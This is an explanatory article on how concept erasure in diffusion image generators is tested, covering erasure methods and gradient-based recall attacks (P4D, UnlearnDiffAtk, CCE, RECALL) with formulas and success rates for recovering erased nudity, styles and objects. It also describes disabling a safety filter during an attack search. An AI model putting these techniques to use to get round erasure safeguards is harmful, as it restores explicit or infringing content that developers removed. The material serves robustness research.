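# Testing for erased concepts in text-to-image generators that can only be reached through an API

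## Concept erasure and the kinds of access a tester can have

Concept erasure, also called unlearning, alters a trained text-to-image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, a particular painter's style, or an object like a church. These generators learn from very large collections of captioned images scraped from the internet, so they can reproduce copyrighted styles and sexually explicit imagery. Developers can instead filter the training data, but training a large model again is expensive, and Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, note that removing one kind of undesired content can expose another. Developers can also place a safety filter outside the generator's weights, but anyone who has the code and the weights can switch it off.

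An erased model that draws no church from the prompt "a photo of a church" may still draw one from another input. Making it do so is called recall, and testing erasure is largely a search for inputs that cause recall. How well testers can search depends on which parts of the generator they can access.

### From a prompt to a picture

Most published work on erasure uses Stable Diffusion, often version 1.4. It is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to reduce the computation that diffusion requires. Stable Diffusion's three main parts are a text encoder, a denoiser and an image autoencoder.

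The text encoder splits a prompt such as "a photo of a church" into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into an array of numbers, the text embedding $c$. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text half of CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, as its text encoder.

The program then draws an array of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. This starting noise has the shape of a latent, the compressed form in which the model builds its image. The denoiser, a type of neural network called a U-Net, receives the noisy latent, the current step number and the text embedding, and predicts the noise in the latent. A fixed rule called the scheduler uses that prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent, and the cycle repeats, often about 50 times. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the final latent into pixels in a single pass.

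The denoiser acquires this skill from a simple exercise. During training, the encoder half of the autoencoder compresses a real image into a clean latent $z_0$, and the training program mixes noise into it:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $\epsilon$ is an array of Gaussian noise of the same shape, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers fix in advance for each step. It falls as $t$ rises, so $z_t$ is nearly the clean latent at small $t$ and nearly pure noise at the last step, $T$. The training loss is the average squared error of the denoiser's guess at the noise:

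$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z_0, c, \epsilon, t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the denoiser's weights, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$ is its prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over captioned training images, noise samples and steps. Gradient-based tests of erasure use this kind of loss too, but they freeze the weights and optimize the input.

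Text reaches the denoiser through its cross-attention layers. Each layer computes queries $Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t)$ from its current picture features $\varphi(z_t)$, and keys $K = W_K c$ and values $V = W_V c$ from the text embedding $c$. Its output is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $d$ is the length of a key. Each region of the emerging picture receives a mixture of the tokens' values, weighted by how well the region's query matches each token's key. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ therefore connect the text to the picture, and several erasure methods change only these matrices.

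One more step strengthens the influence of the prompt. At each step the denoiser runs twice, once with the text embedding and once with the embedding of an empty prompt, $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference between the two results:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\,], \qquad s > 1$$

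This technique is called classifier-free guidance, and $s$ is the guidance scale. Stable Diffusion can also start from a picture supplied by the user. The encoder compresses the picture, the program adds noise according to the noising formula, and denoising begins from there, so the result depends on both the picture and the prompt.

### Ways to erase a concept

The best-known fine-tuning method runs guidance backwards. Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, called it ESD, for Erased Stable Diffusion. It needs the name of the concept and no pictures. A frozen copy of the original denoiser, with weights $\theta^*$, supplies the target for the copy in training. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the loss, which in the notation above is

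$$L_{\mathrm{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing) - \eta\,[\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,\varnothing)\,]\big)\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $c$ is now the embedding of the concept's name and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Ordinary guidance adds the difference between "church" and the empty prompt. ESD trains the model to subtract it, so that the word steers the picture away from churches.

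ESD has two variants. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u fine-tunes the others. According to *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), ESD-x suits concepts that depend on particular words in the prompt, and ESD-u suits visual concepts that can appear whatever the prompt says. Researchers therefore tend to use ESD-x for artists' styles and ESD-u for nudity. Other settings vary too. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) trains its ESD baseline at ten times the learning rate used in *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024). Two papers that report results for "ESD" may have tested different erased models, so their figures need not agree.

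Closed-form editing dispenses with training. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the method of Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, replaces $W_K$ and $W_V$ with the solution of a least-squares problem. For a set $E$ of concepts to erase and a set $P$ to preserve, the new matrix $W$ minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E}\lVert W c_i - v_i^*\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{j \in P}\lVert W c_j - W^{\mathrm{old}} c_j\rVert_2^2$$

The target $v_i^*$ is the old matrix's output for a harmless substitute, such as "art" for an artist's name or the empty prompt for "nudity". The edit takes less than a minute. UCE erased 100 artists at once with little damage to other pictures. Its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, rose from 14.49 to 15.09 (lower is better). At 500 artists, it rose to 72.40.

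The algebra also shows how narrow such an edit is. Write $M$ for the sum of $c\,c^\top$ over all the concepts in $E$ and $P$. Rearranging the published solution gives

$$W = W^{\mathrm{old}} + \sum_{i \in E}(v_i^* - W^{\mathrm{old}}c_i)\,c_i^\top M^{-1}$$

The correction affects an incoming embedding $c'$ only through the products $c_i^\top M^{-1} c'$. Where these are zero, the edited matrix gives the same output for $c'$ as the old one. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* reports that, in practice, paraphrases that evoke a concept without naming it consistently bypass closed-form edits, which describe the target with a few short prompts that name it.

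MACE, a later method, builds on the same idea. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim and Qi (2025) write that it refines the cross-attention weights and adds small modules called adapters to the network, and that it can remove up to 100 concepts. Because certain neurons specialise in certain concepts, ConceptPrune can remove a concept by pruning, or disabling, parts of the network, without retraining.

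Some methods intervene during image generation and leave the model's weights unchanged, so they are not erasure in the strict sense. Safe Latent Diffusion, for instance, alters the guidance formula to steer away from unsafe content. Papers still often test it alongside ESD and UCE under the label of unlearning.

Some of the original erasure methods do not work on newer generators. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* describes ESD as fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, whose scheduler uses flow matching, a way of turning noise into images that is related to diffusion. Newer methods, such as *FlowErase-RL*, are designed for flow-matching models, but most of the measurements below come from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

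### Measuring what remains

The standard score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which a detector finds the erased concept:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(G(y_i)) = k\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of test cases, $y_i$ the input in case $i$, $G$ the erased model, $f$ the detector and $k$ the erased concept. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the detector detects the concept and 0 otherwise. Kim and Qi call the same fraction the "erasure success rate", which is confusing because a lower value means better erasure.

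The detector depends on the concept. *R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) uses three common detectors: NudeNet for nudity, a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection for objects, and a vision transformer fine-tuned on the WikiArt collection of paintings for artists' styles. Prompts for nudity usually come from I2P, a set of 4,703 user-written prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. Few papers run the full set. *R.A.C.E* uses 142 prompts for nudity, 101 for violence and 98 for illegal acts. For objects, researchers often take classes from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and have a language model write the prompts.

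These samples are small. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 50 prompts per object, so an attack success rate (ASR) of 6% for churches means that three of the prompts produced a church. A test case can also involve more than one try. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents RECALL, an attack through the image input that stops as soon as the concept reappears and counts as a failure only if its steps run out first. An ASR therefore depends on the model, the attack, the prompt set and the budget.

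ESD looks fairly successful on unmodified I2P prompts, where Kim, Min and Yang measured an attack success rate of 14% for nudity. The rate rose to 80% when they attacked the same model with UnlearnDiffAtk, which optimises the prompt using gradients from the denoiser. For the church concept, the rates were 16% without the attack and 68% with it. Zhang and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk against their own ESD models and obtained 73.24% for nudity and 60% for church, which gives some idea of how much such results vary between laboratories.

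This is hard to reconcile with the ESD abstract's claim that the erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The losses suggest why the erasure fails. UCE does not change the denoiser's layers outside cross-attention, so those layers still contain what the model learned about the shapes of towers and windows. ESD-u does change them, but its loss covers only the embedding of the concept's name, so it does not directly constrain what the denoiser does with another embedding that produced the same picture before erasure.

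In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham and colleagues applied textual inversion to models that had undergone concept erasure. Textual inversion learns a new word embedding from example images. When the learned embedding replaced a style's name in the prompt, the models generated styles that they no longer produced from the name alone.

Zhang and colleagues note that textual inversion can teach a model to represent objects that were never in its training data, so when it recovers an erased concept, part of what returns may come from the example images rather than the model's weights. That part is probably small for a familiar object, because one learned embedding is tiny compared with the denoiser that generates the image. The objection applies less to prompts made of ordinary tokens, whose embeddings come from a fixed vocabulary. UnlearnDiffAtk's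 80% came from such prompts.

### Training against recall

A fourth family of methods erases concepts through adversarial training. The developer repeatedly searches for an input that still produces the concept, then updates the weights to suppress the concept on that input too.

RACE, the method of Kim, Min and Yang, adds adversarial training to ESD. It searches for a small perturbation $\delta$ of the concept's text embedding $c$, with no component larger than 0.1 in magnitude, that makes the concept reappear. It then applies the ESD loss to $c+\delta$ instead of $c$, so that nearby embeddings also stop producing the concept. To reduce computation, RACE attacks at a single denoising step. ASR for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk fell from 80% to 47%, while FID worsened from 18.88 to 25.16.

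Zhang and colleagues met the same trade-off. When they simply combined ESD with adversarial training, ASR for nudity dropped from 73.24% to 43.48%, but FID rose from 18.18 to 26.48. Their method, AdvUnlearn, penalises departures from the original model on 243 unrelated prompts and trains the text encoder instead of the denoiser. This brought ASR down to 21.13% with an FID of 19.34. Plain ESD on the text encoder, which lacks the penalty, had an ASR of 3.52% but an FID of 59.10. Its ASR was low because the model could no longer draw much of anything, including the erased concept.

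Learned embeddings still got past AdvUnlearn. The method of Pham and colleagues had success rates of 39.44% for nudity, 36% for the church and 28% for the style of Van Gogh, compared with 21.13%, 6% and 2% for UnlearnDiffAtk. Hardening a model against prompts made of tokens evidently gives less protection against the larger space of embeddings that no token produces. Only someone who can feed an embedding directly into the model can search that space.

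### Levels of access

What a tester can try depends on how much of the model is open. Four levels matter here.

| Access | What the tester can do | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run each component separately, feed in any embedding or latent, compute gradients through the denoiser | White-box |
| Known text encoder | Run the text encoder and compute gradients through it; see only the outputs of the rest | Often "black-box" |
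| API taking text and images | Send a prompt and a picture, receive a picture | Black-box |
| API taking text only | Send a prompt, receive a picture | Black-box |

An API lets a customer send requests to a model running on the provider's computers. Each request for an image is called a query.

The label "black-box" covers attacks that need very different kinds of access. Kim, Min and Yang call a method white-box if it uses the U-Net's gradients and black-box otherwise. They therefore count PEZ as black-box, although it builds its prompts with gradients from CLIP, whose text encoder is the one used in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Kim and Qi make nearly the same distinction, between attacks with and without access to the latent diffusion model. Their group without access includes PEZ; Ring-A-Bell, a genetic search over text embeddings; and UPAM, which targets the safety mechanisms of an API. A tester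 who has only an API's web address might not be able to run all three.

A tester who assumes they know which text encoder a model uses may also be wrong. AdvUnlearn alters the text encoder, and Zhang and colleagues showed that the altered version can replace the encoder in other models. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it cut the attack success rate for nudity from 95.74% to 16.20%. If a provider has made such a swap, a tester who computes embeddings with the public copy of CLIP is using the wrong encoder and may have no way to tell from the API.

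Some methods require more than access to the tested model. P4D, another gradient-based attack, uses a second, frozen denoiser as a guide to what the erased model should draw. RECALL doesn't need the original model, but it needs a reference picture of the concept, the weights, and a model that accepts images. Liu and colleagues defend the white-box assumption by arguing that many applications run publicly available versions of Stable Diffusion. Kim and Qi consider access to the diffusion model rare in practice, though essential for stress-testing. Each description fits part of the market, but Kim and Qi's is the relevant one for a closed service.

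The level of access makes a large difference to the attack success rate (ASR). On the ESD model with nudity erased, Kim, Min and Yang measured an ASR of 75% with P4D and 80% with UnlearnDiffAtk, both of which use the denoiser's gradients. PEZ, which uses only CLIP, reached 8%, lower than the 14% achieved by the unmodified I2P prompts.

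## How gradient-based recall uses the model's weights

P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk have an advantage over PEZ because they use the denoiser's weights to calculate how a small change to the prompt would change the denoiser's output. Other methods apply the same calculation to a word embedding or a picture.

In all of these white-box methods, the tester freezes the erased model's weights, picks an input to adjust, and defines a loss that is low when the denoiser behaves as it would when drawing the concept. Backpropagation, which computes gradients layer by layer as it does in training, then shows which direction to move the input.

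### Why the internal loss is cheap

The obvious way to compute a loss would be to generate an image, score it with a detector, and backpropagate from the score to the input, but this takes a lot of computation. With 50 steps and classifier-free guidance, one image takes 100 passes through the denoiser. Each step's input depends on the previous step's output, so backpropagation has to go through the detector, the decoder and all 100 passes. It also needs the intermediate values from every pass, which the computer must either store or recompute. This whole process adjusts the input only once, and an attack may need thousands of adjustments.

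Training a diffusion model avoids this chain, and a tester can avoid it the same way. The noising formula computes the noisy version of a clean latent $z_0$ at any step $t$ directly, so the loss can be computed for one prediction at one random step without generating an image. A tester who has a picture of the concept can compress it into a latent, add noise, run the denoiser once and backpropagate through that single pass.

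One prediction is informative because it already implies a finished picture. Rearranging the noising formula turns a noise prediction $\hat{\epsilon}$ into an estimate of the clean latent:

$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

If two predictions $\hat{\epsilon}$ and $\hat{\epsilon}'$ start from the same noisy latent, their estimates differ by

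$$\lVert \hat{z}_0 - \hat{z}_0' \rVert_2^2 = \frac{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\lVert \hat{\epsilon} - \hat{\epsilon}' \rVert_2^2$$

Two models that predict the same noise therefore agree about the picture, at least as far as anyone can tell from that step.

The signal is also detailed. For a standard 512-pixel image, the latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, so each pass returns 16,384 separate errors. One backward pass converts them into a derivative for every number in the input. A detector that only reports whether a finished picture contains a church gives a tester far less information. Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) say in *Prompting4Debugging* that an earlier method for searching black-box generators requires a lot of computation because it cannot use the denoising steps and so has to rely entirely on queries.

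The single-step loss takes little compute but only approximates the real goal, which is an image containing the concept. Generation takes dozens of steps, each starting from the previous step's output, and guidance amplifies the prompt's effect at every step. A prompt can therefore match the target at one step and still produce an image without the concept. Testers check for this by generating some images during the search, but they don't have to differentiate through the generation process. They also need a target, which can be an image of the concept or a second model that can still generate it.

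### Optimising the tokens of a prompt

P4D, short for Prompting4Debugging, uses a second model. The tester begins with a prompt $P$ that makes the original model draw the concept, generates the picture, compresses it and adds noise up to an arbitrary step $t$. Both denoisers then receive the same noisy latent. The original, with weights $\theta^*$, also receives the embedding of $P$, and the erased model, with weights $\theta$, receives the embedding of a candidate prompt $P'$. Writing $c(\cdot)$ for the text encoder, the loss is

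$$L_{\mathrm{P4D}} = \left\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c(P)) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, t, c(P')) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Both sets of weights stay fixed, and only $P'$ changes. When the loss is small, the erased model responds to $P'$ much as the original model responds to $P$.

A prompt is made of discrete tokens, so it cannot move a small distance in the direction of a gradient. P4D uses a method from PEZ to get around this and produce text that anyone could type. It keeps a continuous vector for each position in the prompt, and for each pass it uses the nearest embedding in the vocabulary in place of each vector. It computes the gradient at those embeddings but applies the update to the continuous vectors. After enough small updates, a vector may come closer to a different token's embedding, which changes the prompt.

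Chin and colleagues ran 3,000 updates per prompt. Every 50 updates, they generated an image from the candidate prompt, for a total of 60 images, and they kept the prompt whose image most resembled the original model's. Each update needs two forward passes, one through each denoiser, and one backward pass. A loss on the finished image would have needed about 50 passes in each direction per update, even at the 25 sampling steps they used, or about 150,000 each way over the whole search.

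P4D has two variants. P4D-N searches for a new 16-token prompt, starting from random tokens. P4D-K keeps the original prompt and inserts one adjustable token after every three of its tokens.

Chin and colleagues kept only the prompts that produced the concept on the original model and failed on the protected one, which left 361 of 854 nudity prompts for ESD. This made the test stricter than most, because the starting success rate was zero. It was looser in another respect, because they generated three images for each optimised prompt and counted a success if any of them contained nudity. P4D-N succeeded on 50.65% of these prompts, P4D-K on 47.19%, and at least one of them on 66.58%. Inserting random tokens where P4D-K puts its optimised ones succeeded on 14.13%, so a modest part of the result needs no optimisation. For French horns, which ESD had erased from another copy of the model, at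 least one variant succeeded on 72.74% of prompts, and for cars on 56.64%.

Running more searches raises the rate further, so a success rate for P4D depends on how many settings the tester tries. When Chin and colleagues tried P4D-N with 8, 16 and 32 tokens, no length was clearly best, and the individual rates on ESD were between 50.65% and 59.00%. At least one of the three searches succeeded on 77.91% of the prompts.

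The same experiments show roughly how much each source of internal information helps. All figures below are for nudity on ESD.

| Method in Chin and colleagues' test | Information that guides the search | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random tokens | None | 0.95% |
| PEZ, matching a picture in CLIP | CLIP only | 12.47% |
| PEZ, matching the added noise | Erased model's denoiser | 26.59% |
| P4D-N | Erased and original denoisers | 50.65% |

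Access to the erased denoiser roughly doubles the rate achieved with CLIP alone, and access to the original, unerased model doubles it again. Anyone testing a closed service may be unable to get the second increase, since the provider may never have released the original model.

White-box access also lets a tester turn off parts of the system. Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts both steer the image away from unwanted content during generation, but they also interfere with P4D's search. Chin and colleagues disabled the safeguard while they optimised the prompts and turned it back on for the test. Against the strictest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, this raised P4D-N's success rate from 25.67% to 40.98%. The safeguard had kept the search from finding weaknesses that were still there, an effect Chin and colleagues call "information obfuscation".

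Chin and colleagues also optimised the continuous vectors directly, without replacing them with real tokens. Surprisingly, this version of P4D-N succeeded on only 13.32% of the ESD prompts. Every real token is a point in the continuous space, so that space must contain all the solutions that P4D-N found, but the optimiser evidently did not reach them. Perhaps unrestricted vectors can match the noise prediction at particular steps but fail over a full generation, while the vocabulary keeps the search close to inputs that the model can handle.

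UnlearnDiffAtk dispenses with the original model. *To Generate or Not?* (2023), the paper that introduced it, also proposes it as a benchmark for robustness. In place of a second denoiser, it needs a picture of the concept. It adds known noise $\epsilon$ to the picture's latent and looks for the prompt that best helps the erased model predict that noise:

$$L_{\mathrm{UDA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, t, c(P')) \right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

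This is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, except that the weights stay fixed and the text varies. The method relies on the fact that a diffusion model can also serve as an image classifier. Given a noisy picture of a church and a choice of captions, the denoiser usually makes its smallest error with the caption that fits best. UnlearnDiffAtk therefore searches for text that gives the erased model a small error on the forbidden picture, as a good caption would. The tester doesn't have to train or run a separate classifier to obtain the gradient.

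PEZ's noise-matching version uses nearly the same loss as UnlearnDiffAtk but scored only 26.59% in Chin and colleagues' test. UnlearnDiffAtk starts from an easier point because it keeps the original prompt and adds a few optimised tokens in front of it. The prompt still describes the scene, so the search only has to undo the erasure. Random tokens also do better with the original prompt, scoring 14.13% when scattered through it, compared with 0.95% on their own.

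P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk do not rank consistently across studies. Kim, Min and Yang found UnlearnDiffAtk slightly ahead on their ESD model, at 80% to P4D's 75%. Liu and colleagues found P4D-N ahead on theirs, at 62.68% to UnlearnDiffAtk's 51.41%. Both groups used 142 nudity prompts from I2P, yet their UnlearnDiffAtk results differ by about 29 points, which is more than the gap between the two attacks in either study.

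RECORD replaces the small continuous updates with coordinate descent, which holds every variable fixed except one, finds a better value for that one, and moves on to the next. In a prompt, the variables are the token positions. The search changes one token at a time and never leaves the vocabulary, so it avoids the awkward step of converting continuous vectors back to words. But CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, so trying every replacement at a single position would mean evaluating the loss 49,408 times. Coordinate methods for prompts therefore need a way to shorten the list, and a gradient can do that. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), which introduced RECORD, claims that the method significantly beats the success rates of earlier attacks. Liu and colleagues did not include RECORD among their baselines, so their comparison neither supports nor weakens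 that claim.

### Learning one embedding

CCE, short for Circumventing Concept Erasure, is the method of Pham and colleagues. It applies textual inversion to the erased model. The tester adds a placeholder word to the text encoder's vocabulary and adjusts only that word's embedding $v$, using a few pictures of the concept:

$$v^* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{z_0,\epsilon,t}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, t, c(v)) \right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

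Here $c(v)$ is the text embedding of a prompt that contains the placeholder. The loss has the same form as UnlearnDiffAtk's, but the search runs over $v$, a single word embedding of 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the result doesn't have to match a real token. The gradient passes from the denoiser's error, through its cross-attention layers and the text encoder, to $v$. The resulting embedding can't be typed as text, so the tester must insert it into the text encoder to use it.

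The success of a learned embedding depends on which model it was learned on. Chin and colleagues learned embeddings for nudity on the original Stable Diffusion, and these succeeded on 11.91% of trials against ESD. Liu and colleagues ran CCE on the erased ESD model itself and measured a success rate of 59.15%. Their prompt sets differed, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but the way ESD works could explain a gap this large. ESD changes the denoiser and leaves the text encoder alone. An embedding learned on the original model is therefore fitted to the original denoiser, whose response to text ESD has changed, while CCE fits its embedding to the altered weights.

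The objection to textual inversion was that the example pictures might teach the model something new. Pham and colleagues found that learning an embedding works poorly for concepts the model never learned, which makes it more likely that a successful embedding draws on knowledge the erasure left behind. The examples may still contribute something, especially for a simple object that the model can assemble from familiar shapes and textures.

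### Optimising a picture

RECALL adjusts an image that accompanies the text prompt, without changing the prompt itself. Liu and colleagues presented the method at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. RECALL needs one reference image of the concept, $x_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and an ordinary prompt that names the concept.

The starting image is mostly noise, with a quarter of the reference mixed in:

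$$x_{\mathrm{init}} = 0.25\,x_{\mathrm{ref}} + 0.75\,\delta, \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The erased model's own image encoder compresses both pictures, which gives a fixed reference latent $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and an adjustable latent $z_{\mathrm{adv}}$. The search then works through up to 50 timesteps, from the noisiest to the cleanest. At each one it adds the same noise to both latents and runs the erased denoiser on each with the same prompt. The loss compares the two predictions:

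$$L_{\mathrm{RECALL}} = \left\lVert \hat{\epsilon}_{\mathrm{ref}} - \hat{\epsilon}_{\mathrm{adv}} \right\rVert_2^2$$

P4D compares two models on one latent, while RECALL compares two latents in one model. Its gradient with respect to the adjustable latent is

$$g = 2\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\; J^{\top}\left(\hat{\epsilon}_{\mathrm{adv}} - \hat{\epsilon}_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the denoiser's output with respect to its noisy input. Written out, $J$ would have 16,384² entries, or about 268 million. Backpropagation computes the product with the error directly, at roughly the cost of a couple of forward passes, but it requires the weights.

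A momentum rule converts the gradient into a move. Liu and colleagues give it as

$$v_i = 0.9\,v_{i-1} + \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_1 + 10^{-8}}, \qquad z_{\mathrm{adv}} \leftarrow z_{\mathrm{adv}} + 0.001\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i)$$

Dividing by $\lVert g \rVert_1$, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, puts gradients from different timesteps on the same scale before the rule adds them. The factor 0.9 keeps most of the previous direction, which smooths the noise in individual gradients. Because the rule uses only the sign of $v_i$, each update moves every number in the latent by 0.001. With 20 iterations at each of 50 timesteps, the updates can move a number by at most 1.0 in total.

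Every five timesteps, the method also mixes a little of the reference back in:

$$z_{\mathrm{adv}} \leftarrow 0.95\,z_{\mathrm{adv}} + 0.05\,z_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

At the end, the decoder turns the latent into an image. The tester gives this image and the unchanged prompt to the erased model, which adds noise to the image and then denoises it, as it would with any image a user supplies.

Liu and colleagues say that RECALL needs no external classifier. This is true of the gradient, but the search stops once the concept reappears, so it still needs some way of recognising the concept. In practice, that means generating an image and running a detector.

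The paper defines the attack as minimising the loss, and its third equation subtracts the gradient. However, its eighth equation, the update above, adds the sign of the gradient, which for a squared error would push the two noise predictions apart. The algorithm listing also has the plus sign, so it is not an isolated misprint, but a sign error in the write-up still seems more likely than a method that increases the loss.

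Two other details differ between the text and the listing. The text describes 20 gradient iterations per timestep, but the listing computes the gradient once before the inner loop and reuses it 20 times. A full run therefore needs 1,000 gradient computations under the text's description but only 50 under the listing. The listing also adds 5% of the reference latent without scaling down the adjustable one. Anyone reproducing RECALL should check all three points against the released code.

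The results alone can't show which sign the experiments used, because the mixing step pulls towards the reference either way. A run of 50 timesteps applies this step ten times. Since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, about 40% of the weight shifts to the reference latent even if the gradient doesn't help. Most successful runs stop well before that point.

Another odd property of the loss is that it reaches zero when $z_{\mathrm{adv}}$ equals $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$, because the denoiser then receives identical inputs. A search that fully minimised it would return the reference picture. RECALL's advantage must come from earlier in the search, perhaps from latents that combine part of the reference with enough noise for the prompt to shape the result. The repeated checks may also help, since each one is another chance to find the concept.

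### What RECALL recovered

Liu and colleagues tested RECALL against ten erasure methods, including ESD, UCE, MACE, AdvUnlearn and ConceptPrune. They used each method to erase four concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. The resulting 40 models were mainly based on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the ten methods, using the 142 I2P prompts for nudity and 50 prompts for each of the other concepts.

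| Input or attack | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 24.30% | 59.60% | 26.40% | 19.00% |
| Prompt and reference picture | 27.74% | 37.20% | 34.60% | 69.20% |
| P4D-N | 57.61% | 92.00% | 49.80% | 38.20% |
| CCE | 50.42% | 77.20% | 55.80% | 60.40% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 63.87% | 97.20% | 62.40% | 59.80% |
| RECALL | 80.77% | 97.40% | 73.40% | 97.00% |

RECALL has the highest average for every concept, and Liu and colleagues summarise its results as a range from 73.40% to 97.40%. They also tried two other sets of nudity prompts, where the averages were 88.20% and 65.44%, the second of which is below that range.

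The Van Gogh column does little to distinguish the stronger attacks. Its test was lenient, counting a success if the detector placed Van Gogh anywhere among its ten most likely artists. Ordinary prompts passed 59.60% of the time, and UnlearnDiffAtk came within 0.2 percentage points of RECALL. The test for churches and parachutes was stricter, requiring the object to be the classifier's top choice.

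RECALL's lead is clearest for parachutes, where it beat UnlearnDiffAtk by 37.2 points. Much of this lead may come from the reference picture itself, since the unmodified reference raised the rate from 19.00% to 69.20%. For nudity, the unmodified reference barely improved on the prompt alone, while RECALL's optimised picture added more than 50 points.

The averages also don't show how much results differ between erasure methods. On the I2P nudity prompts, RECALL's rate never fell below 59.86%, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk's dropped to 8.45% on one of the ten models. Churches were harder. RECALL reached 96% on ESD and 68% on UCE, but only 20% on one model where CCE reached 26%, a difference of three prompts out of 50.

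Liu and colleagues also included WACE, a set of probes by Lu and colleagues that act on the noise used in generation. The stronger, classifier-guided version averaged 57.04% on the I2P nudity prompts, about the same as P4D-N.

On the nudity task, a successful RECALL attack took about 64 seconds on average, compared with about 232 for UnlearnDiffAtk, 238 for P4D-N and 243 for WACE's classifier-guided probe. These averages exclude failed attacks and prompts that worked without optimisation. A tester facing a robust model would spend more time per prompt, because every failed search runs to its limit.

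Since RECALL never changes the text prompt, its images also stay closer to what the user asked for. Liu and colleagues measured this with the CLIP score, which is higher when the image matches the text more closely. RECALL averaged 30.28, UnlearnDiffAtk 28.00 and P4D 25.00. CCE's score of 20.01 is expected, because in their tests a placeholder word replaced the entire prompt.

The subject of the reference image mattered more than its source. The main experiments used images from generators that could still draw the concepts. They came from an uncensored version of Flux for three concepts and from Stable Diffusion 2.1 for Van Gogh. Three pictures downloaded from the internet worked about as well. On ESD, the success rate across all four references ranged from 71.83% to 86.62% for nudity and from 92% to 96% for churches. References only partly related to the concept worked less well. With a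 picture of a bird or a clothed person, RECALL's success rate on nudity fell towards the rate for the prompt alone.

Increasing the reference's share of the starting image raised the success rate until the benefit levelled off at a share of about 30%, but agreement with the prompt peaked at 25%, so Liu and colleagues chose that value. Changing the scheduler typically altered the success rate by less than one percentage point.

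The attack also worked on newer versions of Stable Diffusion. Against UCE, it recovered nudity in 70.42% of cases on version 2.0 and 68.31% on version 2.1, and churches in 92% and 94%. Both versions are latent diffusion models with a U-Net, so these results are little evidence of how the attack would perform on flow-matching generators.

### The internal quantities each method reads

Every method so far requires several kinds of access at once. Besides computing gradients, a tester has to run the image encoder separately, choose the timestep and supply their own noisy latent. The table lists these requirements for the four methods other than RECORD.

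| Method | Input it changes | Denoiser outputs it reads | Where the gradient ends | What the tester must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | Tokens of the prompt | Noise predictions of the erased and original models | Token embeddings, through the text encoder | The original model and a prompt that works on it |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Tokens in front of the prompt | Noise prediction of the erased model | Tokens, through the text encoder | A picture of the concept |
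| CCE | One word embedding | Noise prediction of the erased model | That embedding, through the text encoder | Several pictures of the concept |
| RECALL | Latent of an image | Two noise predictions of the erased model | That latent, through the denoiser only | One picture of the concept |

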